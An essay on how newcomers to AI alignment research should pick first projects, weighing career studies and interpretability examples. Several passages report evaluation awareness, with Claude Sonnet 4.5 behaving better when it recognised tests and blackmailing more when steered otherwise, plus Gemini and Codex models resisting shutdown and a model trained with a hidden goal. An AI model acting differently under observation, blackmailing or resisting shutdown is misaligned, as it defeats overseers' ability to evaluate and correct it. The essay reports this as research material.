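Even if Wentworth is right about selection, his post is a strange basis for telling the average newcomer to start with the hardest problem. Alice did that, and she left technical alignment. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people, with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they can see ways to approach the core problems that others can't. He has tried to train people and now believes there is no substitute for years of technical study. A fellow without that background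 could reasonably decide to spend their first project acquiring some of it.

One later reviewer of Wentworth's post said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another liked the post but thought that people with sufficiently developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without directly trying to solve the big problem. Most newcomers don't meet that condition, so even this defence of technique-first work applies mainly to people with experience.

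### Deference and the sparse autoencoder fad

A newcomer who borrows a technique also borrows assumptions about what is worth doing. In November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who spent about a decade on what he considers the hard problem of alignment, advised people who want to work on the same problem to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions. He considers this normal and necessary at first, but thinks it will probably stop them from contributing much to the core problems. He suggests that they work out where they are deferring and gradually investigate those questions themselves. Otherwise, he warns, people can go for years without questioning their assumptions, even where doing so would have changed what they worked on, and by then they are stuck in a research life built on those assumptions.

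His main exercise is the Builder/Breaker game, in which someone proposes a way to make AI safe and then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests that beginners break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two of their own and break those too. He recommends mostly using complete proposals for a useful, safe system, because people who study only one component can easily assume that another handles the difficult part, which then never gets solved.

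Benson-Tilsen warns that the problems he considers most important are hard to explain to funders and employers, so people who work on them will probably have less money, less mentorship and fewer people to work with. He suggests balancing this work with some that is more conventional, and says that anyone who mainly wants a job should look for a different guide. He also says his advice isn't the consensus and that he gives it without evidence. But a fellow could learn something from playing Builder/Breaker for an afternoon each week alongside a much more ordinary project, without accepting the rest of his views.

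The history of sparse autoencoders shows how deferring to a popular technique can go wrong. A sparse autoencoder learns many patterns, called latents, and describes each set of a model's activations as a combination of only a few of them. Researchers hoped the latents would match the concepts the model was using, so that people could read those concepts from its activations.

Much of the field had worked on sparse autoencoders for years before Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether these helped with a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. The task was to detect when a user intended harm, including when the user disguised the request with tricks that the detector hadn't seen in training. The researchers compared detectors based on sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained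 directly on a model's activations.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single latent couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods gave similar results on that kind of task too.

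The DeepMind team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still expected to use them for purposes such as investigating strange behaviour in models.

Nanda, who worked on both studies, thinks newcomers are especially likely to get caught in this kind of fad. They catch up by reading papers from the last few years, which emphasise a technique's early promise, and may not realise that the people who wrote them have moved on. He still encourages projects that use sparse autoencoders as a tool or a baseline for another purpose. But he advises against projects whose only motivation is a technical hook like "what if we used SAEs for X?", unless there is a good argument for them.

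Newcomers' deference to senior researchers is only partly to blame, because the senior researchers made the same bet. Nanda's team cared about making AI safer throughout, and he thinks the early work made some sense when the method seemed like it might transform the field. Their important goal didn't help them predict that the method would disappoint. They found out by comparing it with a simple alternative on a concrete task. A fellow could run a similar comparison, since the team used about 9,000 prompts and an open model with nine billion parameters, for which it had already released sparse autoencoders.

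### Can a beginner tell which problems matter?

The main objection to all four arguments is that a beginner can't reliably tell which problems are important. Experienced researchers disagree about this too. Wentworth uses debate as his example of a topic on which Bob can be productive without making any progress on what matters. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo lists research on overseeing powerful models among the most promising directions, and within it he most often recommends working on debate. He also thinks many newcomers overrate Wentworth's own line of research, on whether different minds arrive at the same natural concepts. A fellow who asked both of them for an important first problem could get two incompatible answers and have no way to choose between them.

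The fellow would then have to trust one of them, and so defer on the goal instead of the technique, or trust their own judgement, which is probably worse than deferring on either. Benson-Tilsen sees this danger too, and says that newcomers who try to question everything often pick the easiest question, such as what "alignment" even means, and use it to avoid hearing what more experienced people have learned. Ngo thinks people may eventually notice that everyone else seems to be missing the point about something, but he expects this only after a lot of hands-on work. A few top researchers told him it had never happened to them.

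Ngo warns juniors about conceptual research that never reaches code or theorems, and this is a serious problem for the approach Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen favour. If a fellow spends ten weeks thinking about the core of alignment and the idea is bad, they may not find out in that time. Code fails to run and proofs have gaps, but a bad argument can seem convincing for a long time, particularly to the person who made it. Builder/Breaker helps a little, but a beginner who can't see why a plan would fail may decide that it works.

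The warning applies much less well to Schulman's kind of goal-first research, since he had to write code and could see whether the robot ran. Ngo also isn't against thinking about importance. He expects most projects and even most research directions to fail, so he tells people to look hard for the basic reasons a direction should succeed before they commit to it. He calls this a type of conceptual research, meant to guide someone's own experiments or proofs.

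He even thinks that in alignment theory, asking the right question often matters more than getting concrete results. To invent game theory, for example, someone first had to think to ask what the best strategy was in a precisely defined game between two players. But he believes that success in this area takes exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions, and very few people have all of these when they choose their first project.

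## Do early habits of working on unimportant problems last?

A newcomer who can't yet tell which problems matter might start on an unimportant one and plan to choose better later. According to the persistence claim, this plan often fails because early habits last. Most of the support for the claim comes from stories like Hamming's about the chemists at his lunch table. The ones he never heard of again may have been stuck in a habit, but they may also have preferred safe problems all along or lacked the ability to work on harder ones.

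A fellowship could test the claim that these early habits last by randomly assigning 200 newcomers to important or unimportant first projects of about the same difficulty. Five years later, experienced researchers would score the importance of each person's current work without knowing how that person had started. If the claim is true, the people who began on unimportant projects should score lower on average. Finding no difference would mean the claim is false, at least for projects of that length.

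The size of the difference and how long it lasts also matter. A fellow could ignore an effect that wears off after one more project. Hardly anyone would defend the strict claim that people who start on unimportant problems never leave them, because a single counterexample would refute it.

### Why a habit might form

There are several ways in which a first project could shape later ones:

- Skills can tie a researcher to one method. After a year of work on steering vectors, someone has working code and a good sense of what goes wrong. Another steering project will take them much less time than a first project on anything else, so it can look like the better choice even if the result would matter less.
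- Researchers may learn the wrong taste. Reviewers accept or reject a paper long before anyone knows whether it mattered. People who learn from the feedback they get will become good at predicting acceptances.
- Employers and funders judge people on what they have already done. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, note that scientists need a steady stream of publications to win promotion and grants, and often get it by adding small results to research they already have under way.

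Two of these would hold people to a topic or method whether or not it was important, so someone who started on an important topic would find it just as hard to leave. This supports the goal-first mentors' case, since a good start would also last. However, a fellow who confidently misjudged a topic as important would be stuck with it. Topics can also lose their importance, as sparse autoencoders did after people had built their skills around them.

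### The same pattern without any habit

The rival explanation is selection. Some people like easy problems, so they choose them at the start of their careers and again ten years later. In that case, their first project reflects their preferences but doesn't affect what they do next.

An invented example shows how a correlation between first and later projects could mislead. Suppose that 50 out of 100 newcomers like easy problems and choose an unimportant project 80% of the time, whatever they did before. The other 50 choose one 20% of the time. On average, 50 people start on an unimportant project, and 34 of them (68%) are working on one later. Of the 50 who start on an important project, 16 (32%) are later working on an unimportant one. People who start on unimportant projects are therefore more than twice as likely to be working on them later, even though the first project made no difference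 to anybody's later choice. If a fellowship had assigned the first projects at random, an average of 50% of each group would later have been working on unimportant projects.

Habit and selection could both contribute to the pattern. How much is habit matters to mentors, because they can change a fellow's first project but probably not the fellow's temperament. Selection also affects who stays in the field. In Wentworth's account of streetlighting, people who try hard problems and get nowhere leave, so a study of those who remain would miss them.

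Nobody seems to have run the lottery, but less drastic comparisons could help:

- Some researchers have to change topic for reasons unrelated to their own preferences, for example because a mentor leaves or a company closes a project. If they later choose better or worse problems than similar colleagues who stayed put, selection is an unlikely explanation.
- A fellowship could ask fellows to rank the same 20 research proposals before and after their project. If people who spent ten weeks on something trivial began to rank trivial proposals higher, that would be fairly direct evidence that the work had changed their taste.
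- When a grant for a particular topic runs out, researchers who stayed only for the money should start to move.

Studies of scientists' careers mostly use publication records, and they usually measure which topics people publish on, how often and how far they switch topics, and how many citations, grants or prizes they get. None of these measures importance. A physicist can move from a trivial question about superconductors to a central one without changing topic, or change topic completely and still work on trivial questions. Citations are a bit closer, but they measure attention. A paper that made a small improvement to sparse autoencoders when they were fashionable could get many citations from other papers that did the same.

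### How far scientists move from their first topics

Jia and colleagues studied 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. They compared each physicist's first eight papers with the last eight. The journals' own classification divides physics into 67 broad topics, so the researchers could work out what share of the papers' attention went to each topic at either end of a career. They then calculated a change score:

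J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the lists of topic shares for the early and late papers. The score is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the two lists have no topic in common. For example, a physicist whose early papers are all on superconductivity scores about 0.29 if her late papers are split evenly between superconductivity and magnetism. She scores about 0.68 if three quarters of her late papers are on magnetism and the rest are on superconductivity.

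Most physicists had low scores, and the number at each score fell exponentially as the score rose. Very few moved to a completely different area.

Jia and colleagues also found that physicists returned to recent topics more often than to their earliest ones, which weakens the apparent evidence for persistence. They took the first five combinations of topics that each physicist published on, waited until all five had appeared, and counted which ones the physicist returned to. If scientists mostly returned to whatever they had done most, they would have returned more often to the earliest topics, which had more time to accumulate papers.

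Physicists usually seem to move to a topic close to their last one. When the researchers replaced each person's topics with randomly chosen ones, most of the simulated careers ended far from their first topic. So physicists stay near their first topic largely because each change is small.

If alignment researchers move in the same way, the general area of a first project probably matters more than the project itself. A fellow who does a trivial experiment on how models behave when they detect a test is still only a step or two from an important one, but would have further to go from a technique that nobody needs. This somewhat supports making a rough judgment of importance at the start, while leaving room for a small first project.

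The study can't separate habit from selection, since physicists who love superconductors would also have low scores. The 16-paper requirement also excludes people who left physics early, including any who left because their first topic was bad.

### What it costs to switch

If changing topic is hard, newcomers have more reason to choose well the first time. Hill and colleagues found that established researchers who move to a new research community have more trouble publishing and get fewer citations, apparently because their expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the old one. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied whether this penalty also applies at the start of a research career, when people have much less to leave behind.

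They analysed all 171,347 PhD applications to a large public university from 2013 to 2023 and measured how far the subject of each applicant's last degree was from the subject they were applying for. The subjects differed in 38.5% of cases. After accounting for grades, test scores and other background, the average switch was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. This is a small absolute difference of 0.8 percentage points, compared with an overall admission rate of 15%.

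Students who had switched also took longer to finish. At any given time, the average switcher was 10.7% less likely to graduate than a student who had stayed in the same subject, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 19%. Switchers published about as much as other students and received about as many citations. They weren't clearly more likely to be among the most cited fifth of their year, so there was no sign that switching is a risk that occasionally leads to great success.

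Xiang and colleagues conclude that missing training and doubts about fit probably account for part of the penalty, because applicants have little reputation to lose. Applicants recommended by someone who had published in the new field seemed to face only about a quarter of the penalty. This result wasn't statistically significant on the main measure, though it was on two others. A fellow who wants to leave an unimportant topic might likewise benefit from finding a mentor in the new one before applying for anything.

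The admissions data also show selection, because applicants who switched already had lower undergraduate grades than other applicants, by about 0.08 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers accounted for grades and other background, the estimated admission penalty fell from 1.05 to 0.80 percentage points, though they had this information for only about half of the applications. Adjustments like this can only account for recorded differences, and universities don't record whether an applicant likes easy problems.

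A penalty of this size would slow people down but wouldn't trap many of them. Ten weeks on a project should also tie a fellow to a topic less than a whole degree would, though the tie could strengthen if the fellow spends a funded extension on the same topic and then gets a job because of it. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which scientists avoided large changes of topic even when substantial grants were available for them. So if people do get stuck, money probably isn't the only reason.

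### How often and how far people switch

Researchers who expect to leave their first topic may plan to try several. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) report discouraging results for them in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*. They studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. For each physicist, they linked any two papers that shared a reference, treated clusters of linked papers as topics, and calculated how likely the physicist was to change topics from one paper to the next.

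The most productive 10% of these physicists switched less often than the group as a whole during the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers may not look like leaders in any one field, and so get fewer citations.

The results could also mean that unsuccessful people switch topics. A physicist whose first two projects fail has little to publish and a good reason to try something else. The later pattern may come largely from running a research group, because a professor with five students on five topics will seem to change topic with almost every paper. Anyone with 50 papers has also had a productive career by ordinary standards, although the researchers got similar results for people with at least 20.

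*Become a better you* (2021) reports an apparently opposite finding. The more scientists changed direction between their early and late papers, the more likely their late papers were to get more citations than their early ones. But scientists whose early papers got few citations had more reason to leave their field and more room to improve, so some of this pattern would probably appear even if changing direction didn't help them.

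The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Zeng and colleagues compared scientists with each other and counted how often they switched. The later study compared scientists with their younger selves and measured how far they had moved. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) points out that simple counts treat short and long moves alike, and combines both measures. Someone who leaves a poor first topic once and then settles down would hardly count as a frequent switcher. For a newcomer worried about getting stuck, that one move matters much more than the total number of switches.

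### Exploring before committing

The order in which people try topics and settle on one may matter more than how often they switch. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied hot streaks, periods in which a person produces much of their highest-impact work close together. They covered 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. They measured scientists' impact by the citations each paper received within ten years.

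They scored how widely people spread their work before and during a hot streak with the formula

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i and n is the number of papers. Someone who writes four papers on four topics scores 1, while two papers on each of two topics give 0.5. Four papers on the same topic score 0.

Scientists spread their work more widely than expected before a hot streak and narrowed it once the streak began. Exploration followed by focus was 19.2% more likely to coincide with the start of a hot streak than with a randomly placed start. Exploration without later focus was less likely to coincide with the start of a streak than with a random one, and so was focus without earlier exploration.

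John Fenn, one of the scientists in the data, had his hot streak late in his career, after a period of unusually varied research. During the streak he worked on electrospray ionisation, which gives large molecules an electric charge so that instruments can weigh them, and he won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2002. His early research evidently didn't determine what he worked on later.

These results give the most support to starting with small, varied projects, provided the researcher then commits to one direction. Liu and colleagues also compared people with their own usual behaviour. Even those who normally stuck to one thing explored more than usual before a hot streak, so the pattern isn't just a difference between adventurous and cautious people.

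But cause and effect could easily run the other way, with scientists focusing because they have found a good topic. Someone who finds something promising will stop looking around and work on it, while someone who finds nothing has to keep looking. If that is why they focus, advising a newcomer to focus after a fixed period of exploration wouldn't help them find a good topic. The topic that scientists settled on tended not to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had tried, which suggests they chose with some care.

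Several small projects with one technique wouldn't necessarily count as exploration in this study. A fellow who runs six steering experiments may learn a lot about steering, but six papers on that topic would score close to 0 for exploration. The study also looks at published papers over periods of years, so it doesn't show whether someone with ten weeks should try three topics or one.

Researchers can also vary their early training by having more than one supervisor. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and measured success by how many PhD students each later supervised. Scientists who had more than one supervisor themselves did better. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely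 to supervise none. The number of PhD students is a poor measure of success in alignment, where many good researchers work at companies and never supervise any.

### Staying close to a mentor's topic

Many newcomers take their first topic from a mentor, so it helps to know what happens to those who stay with it. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, traced 37,157 mentors and protégés who published between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors tend to attract good students, which makes it hard to tell how much the mentoring helps. The researchers therefore compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with others who had looked similar up to that point, matching them on 11 attributes, including citations, number of students and university rank.

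Protégés of the future prizewinners were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves. Across the whole sample, protégés were more successful if they studied different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. Protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentor had nearly four fifths lower odds of winning a prize than those who wrote none with them (a difference of 1.5 in log odds).

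This seems to favour newcomers who move away from their mentor's topic. However, the matching made only the mentors comparable, not the protégés who stayed close and those who broke away. The most talented or confident students may be more likely both to choose their own topics and to win prizes. *Exaptation* (2024), which covers more than 500,000 mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, has the same problem. It found that exceptional mentees often departed from their mentors' paths, but an ordinary mentee wouldn't necessarily become exceptional by doing so.

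In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained in American laboratories between 1985 and 2009 and went on to run their own. Over their first ten years of independence, scientists whose research overlapped more with their adviser's were more likely to win a major research grant from the National Institutes of Health. They also published more papers and got more citations. The researchers think this is mainly because advisers pass on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, and that the adviser's status matters less. They found no link between overlap and how disruptive the early work was.

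The time limit may explain part of the disagreement. In the study by Ma and colleagues, protégés of mentors who never won a prize did better for about ten years after graduating, averaging 37 citations a year compared with 28 for protégés of future prizewinners. The future prizewinners' protégés overtook them only after that, so anyone who had stopped counting at ten years would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the mentors. Ma and colleagues compared types of mentor, so their result doesn't prove that the advantage of staying close to an adviser's topic would also reverse. But it is a good reason not to judge a first topic by early success.

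Ding and colleagues' sample leaves out everyone who never got a faculty position, so it is hard to say what a trainee should expect. Their results also fit the persistence claim quite well. If grants and citations go to people who stay near their first topic, scientists have a good reason to stay there for ten years whether or not the topic matters. A goal-first mentor could reply that newcomers should therefore find an adviser who works on something important. That is probably right, but the adviser could still suggest a small first project.

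### Jason Wei's incremental papers

Wei is a counterexample to the strict version of the claim. He blames some of his incremental work in 2021 on chasing conference acceptances. He still considers acceptances a fine aim for someone applying to PhD programmes or jobs, but says he took it a bit too far. In January 2022, he and his colleagues released the chain-of-thought prompting paper, which showed that large language models solve more reasoning problems if the prompt contains examples worked out step by step. It became one of the best-known results in the field.

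Wei had also changed direction before, when he realised he wasn't making much progress on AI for medical images. He gave it up completely and moved to language. He thinks researchers need to notice when they are continuing only because of the time they have already spent.

He gives his collaborators a lot of credit for his taste. He says working closely with an extremely successful researcher was a little stressful but forced him to improve, because such people aren't interested in incremental ideas. He sought out people like this, and found that busy researchers had more time for him if he worked with their students or the people they managed. If he is right that his collaborators improved his taste, feedback can correct a researcher's taste as well as distort it. A newcomer who had learned to please reviewers could recover by working with people who are harder to impress.

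One successful case doesn't show how often researchers move on from incremental work. Many people know about Wei because his later work succeeded, and far fewer would read an essay by someone still writing incremental papers. There would probably be someone like him whether 10% or 90% of researchers moved on. He also had access to collaborators most newcomers can't get. He describes only some of his work from 2021 as incremental, so he may never have had a settled habit of it.

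We also can't know whether he would have succeeded sooner by working only on important problems from the start, or whether he would have lacked the skills to succeed. To find out how common his path is, someone would have to follow a large group of researchers who were chasing conference acceptances in 2021, including those who have since left research.

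## Can one project be both important and tractable?

Newcomers would have less reason to worry about getting stuck on unimportant problems if a small first project could also be an important one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sets out a method for finding such projects. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now wants to work on whatever most improves the chance of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team wrote for people who already do interpretability research, but most of the method would suit any experiment on an AI model.

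### From a theory of change to an experiment

The team recommends four steps for what it calls a focused project, and its main example is about models that notice they are being tested:

1. Start with a theory of change. People need to be able to check how well aligned future models are.
2. Choose a "North Star", a nearer goal that would remove one obstacle. Here it is to stop models from acting differently in tests.
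3. Find a proxy task, which researchers can measure today and which tracks progress towards the North Star. For instance, take a current model that behaves differently because it has noticed a test, and try to remove the difference.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Only build something more complicated if these fail.

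Researchers need a proxy task because they can't experiment on models that don't exist yet. To judge a proxy task, the team asks whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda said that an objective task helps researchers find true results, because it is very easy to fool yourself. But a true result can still be useless, so he also wants the task to be a decent stand-in for something that matters.

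Hamming said a problem is important only if you have a reasonable attack on it. These steps are a fairly systematic way to look for such an attack.

The team took its example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting it from the model's activations raised the misalignment rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

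The 8% figure needs some care because the vector might have contained a concept related to misbehaviour, in which case it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened with Sonnet, but thinks it is important to check.

The project started with a technique rather than the four steps. According to Google DeepMind, somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then blackmailed more often. The team still uses the same problem to illustrate working from a goal. So a fellow who already has an idea for an experiment can use the steps to check whether it is worth doing.

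### The ten-week fellow's version

The four steps turn both of the ten-week fellow's badly scoped questions into something like "Can a steering vector make this model behave the same way in a test as it does in ordinary use?"

A fellow would first need a model that shows evaluation awareness. The models that Heidari and colleagues steered rarely remarked on tests even before steering, so there was little to suppress. Claude's activations aren't public, but Hua and colleagues have trained an open model to show evaluation awareness, and the fellow could start with that.

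Next they would need a number. Suppose the model does something unwanted in 30% of conversations that look like ordinary use and in 5% of those that look like tests. With steering, it does so in 20% of the tests. The share of the gap that steering closed is

(s − t) / (u − t) = (20 − 5) / (30 − 5) = 60%

where u is the rate in ordinary use, t the rate in tests and s the rate in tests with steering. (These figures are invented.) The fellow should also add the same vector in ordinary conversations. If the rate there jumps from 30% to 45%, the vector is probably making the model behave worse in general, and the 60% is much less impressive.

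It is important here to count actions as well as remarks about being tested. Lindsey's team found several vectors that completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests but didn't increase blackmail. A fellow who counted only remarks would have called all of them successes.

The fellow may also have to give up on steering. If telling the model in the prompt that it is talking to a real user closes the gap just as well, that is the better method. Nanda's team had a similar experience when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so the team stopped there without using any interpretability tools. (Another group, Palisade,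 later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.)

This can annoy someone who wanted to learn about steering, but they would still learn to make a vector, run a fair comparison and look for side effects. They would also have a result to show in week ten, even if every method failed.

### Exploration with a time limit

The team also supports exploratory projects, in which curiosity decides what to try next. It suggests three precautions:

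- Start in a "robustly useful setting", where findings are likely to matter under several theories of change. Examples are real cases of deception by deployed models, and models that reason in writing before they answer.
- Set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, and pauses at least every few days to ask what the big idea is.
- At the end, look for a proxy task that could show the insight is real. If there isn't one after a serious attempt, try another approach or another project.

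Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task can set a second time limit, but the team advises against a third. For a fellow, each two-week period is a fifth of the programme, so two would leave six weeks, which is still enough time to do something else.

The check at the end can be very simple, such as predicting how a specific change to the model will affect it. But the team doesn't want researchers to phrase it purely in interpretability terms. Saying that a sparse autoencoder's latent seems to represent evaluation awareness and affects the model's output would be weak evidence. It is better to show that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail more, because people can understand and care about that result whatever they think of the technique.

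The team describes slightly tidied versions of two exploratory projects by MATS fellows. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. If the fellows supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

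The other fellows, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, were studying why models make things up. They came across latents that seemed to be active only when a model could recall facts about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have replied that it didn't know, or reply that it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

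Both pairs found their proxy task after the discovery. The team allows this, but it makes the check easier to pass, since a researcher with a result can nearly always find some task where it looks good. The check mostly tests whether the insight is true. Most of the evidence that the insight matters comes from the choice of setting, which is made before the exploration begins. If a fellow asks what else steering vectors can do in GPT-2, a neat prediction at the end won't make the answer important, but even a modest answer to the same question might be important if the model deceives its users.

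A fellow who starts from a technique can check at two points whether the project is important. Before starting, they can ask whether anyone would care what happens in the setting they plan to study, which takes less work than checking later. After two weeks, they can ask whether the result helps with any task that someone outside the project wants done.

Google DeepMind often recommends that early-stage researchers mix the two routes by starting in a useful setting, picking a tentative proxy task, working on it for a few days, and then keeping or changing it. The team did this with records of Gemini 3 Pro's training. It first looked for any weird behaviour and for signs that the model could tell it was being tested. It found some of both, including a frustrated model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The team could have chosen many other goals, but says its work was much less productive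 before it chose one.

### Why the team changed course

Some of the team's reasons apply at least as much to newcomers. Models now show scheming, deception and evaluation awareness that earlier models didn't, so researchers can directly study what they could once only speculate about. Anyone with an open model can study some of these behaviors. The easiest methods to try also need the least compute, which helps people who don't have a company's computers.

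The team also learned from its work on sparse autoencoders how easily it could fool itself. It spent months improving a score for how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations before testing them on practical tasks, although nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. A beginner is probably even easier to fool and has only ten weeks.

Other reasons depend on experience. The team chooses problems by comparative advantage, which is its skill at working with models' internals and investigating strange behaviour. A newcomer doesn't have a comparative advantage yet, except perhaps from an earlier degree. The team also gave up on complete reverse-engineering after making limited progress. A newcomer can learn from this only by trusting the team's account, which other experienced researchers still disagree with.

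The team's views on timing apply only partly to a first project. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. A first project can also be useful by improving the researcher's later work. But if AGI is only two years away, there is little later work to prepare for, so the project's result matters more.

### Breakthroughs without a theory of change

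Richard Ngo commented under the Google DeepMind post that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thinks this reasoning steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity.

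*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case using Galileo, who improved the telescope from threefold to twentyfold magnification. He showed it to the Venetian senate, which doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to ask what thinking is, even if they have no practical reason to.

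A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and edited his post to say more about the debate over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. With that context, Galileo is quite a good example of combining the two approaches, because he had a new instrument and a famous open question, and he could check the answer by looking.

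These examples are as selective as Hamming's biographies of great scientists. Newton's curiosity also led him to alchemy, which people usually leave out when they argue for following one's curiosity.

The team partly accepts the objection. It says that undirected work might produce the largest insights, that its own members disagree about how much to prioritise it, and that some of the field should do it. But the team expects researchers to do too much undirected work because they enjoy it. It also says that researchers can stay on a hard problem after the two-week limit, either by trying a different approach or by deciding to carry on if they still have ideas.

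A harder case for the team is a MATS project that Christina Lu led under Lindsey. It started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in the model's activations seemed to correspond to this character. They had practical tasks, such as making the model harder to trick into misbehaving, only after noticing this. Google DeepMind admits that the project might not have succeeded if the researchers had tried to devise proxy tasks from the beginning.

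It attributes this success to Lindsey's excellent research taste and his team's early access to new models, where almost any investigation could find something. It says few readers are likely to have either. A fellow could get both from a mentor like Lindsey, so the mentor probably matters more here than the fellow's own experience. Without such a mentor, a newcomer who spends two months on a vague question has a good chance of ending the fellowship without results.

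Ngo still wants people to check their ideas, as his advice to newcomers showed, but he objects to choosing ideas by their predicted impact. In the same discussion he said he wants more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He worries that work on a goal such as stopping models from acting differently in tests could drift towards collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Whichever side is right, a fellow with ten weeks is much more likely to make an incremental contribution than a breakthrough.

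### When the metric replaces the understanding

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding a model or to improving a metric, and that trying to do both is a trap. Looking inside a model takes extra work. If a project also has to beat methods that skip this work, researchers may drop whatever doesn't raise the score, even if they were learning from it.

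The team itself warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. For example, a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and miss all strategic deception. The team recommends regularly asking how someone could succeed at the proxy task without getting closer to the North Star, and changing the task if it stops tracking that goal.

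Another reply is that a proxy task can measure understanding. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. They couldn't do well without learning something about the model. But the proxy was flawed because they had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

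In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that the field should keep aiming for full understanding. Gao compares using fixes that nobody understands to repairing software by switching settings on and off until it runs. Such a fix might stop working at any time, whereas people who know why a method works have some idea of what could break it. This is a fair worry about the steering vector for Sonnet, which worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

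Gao says that researchers can still get feedback on a "circuit", a small part of a network that is supposed to explain a behaviour, by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, a well-known circuit for one simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it trains special models to make this possible. Many of the resulting circuits take only a day to understand fully, so this work could be tractable for a beginner too. Gao disagrees with Nanda's team mainly about which measurements show progress. The team wants researchers to validate even ambitious work on practical tasks.

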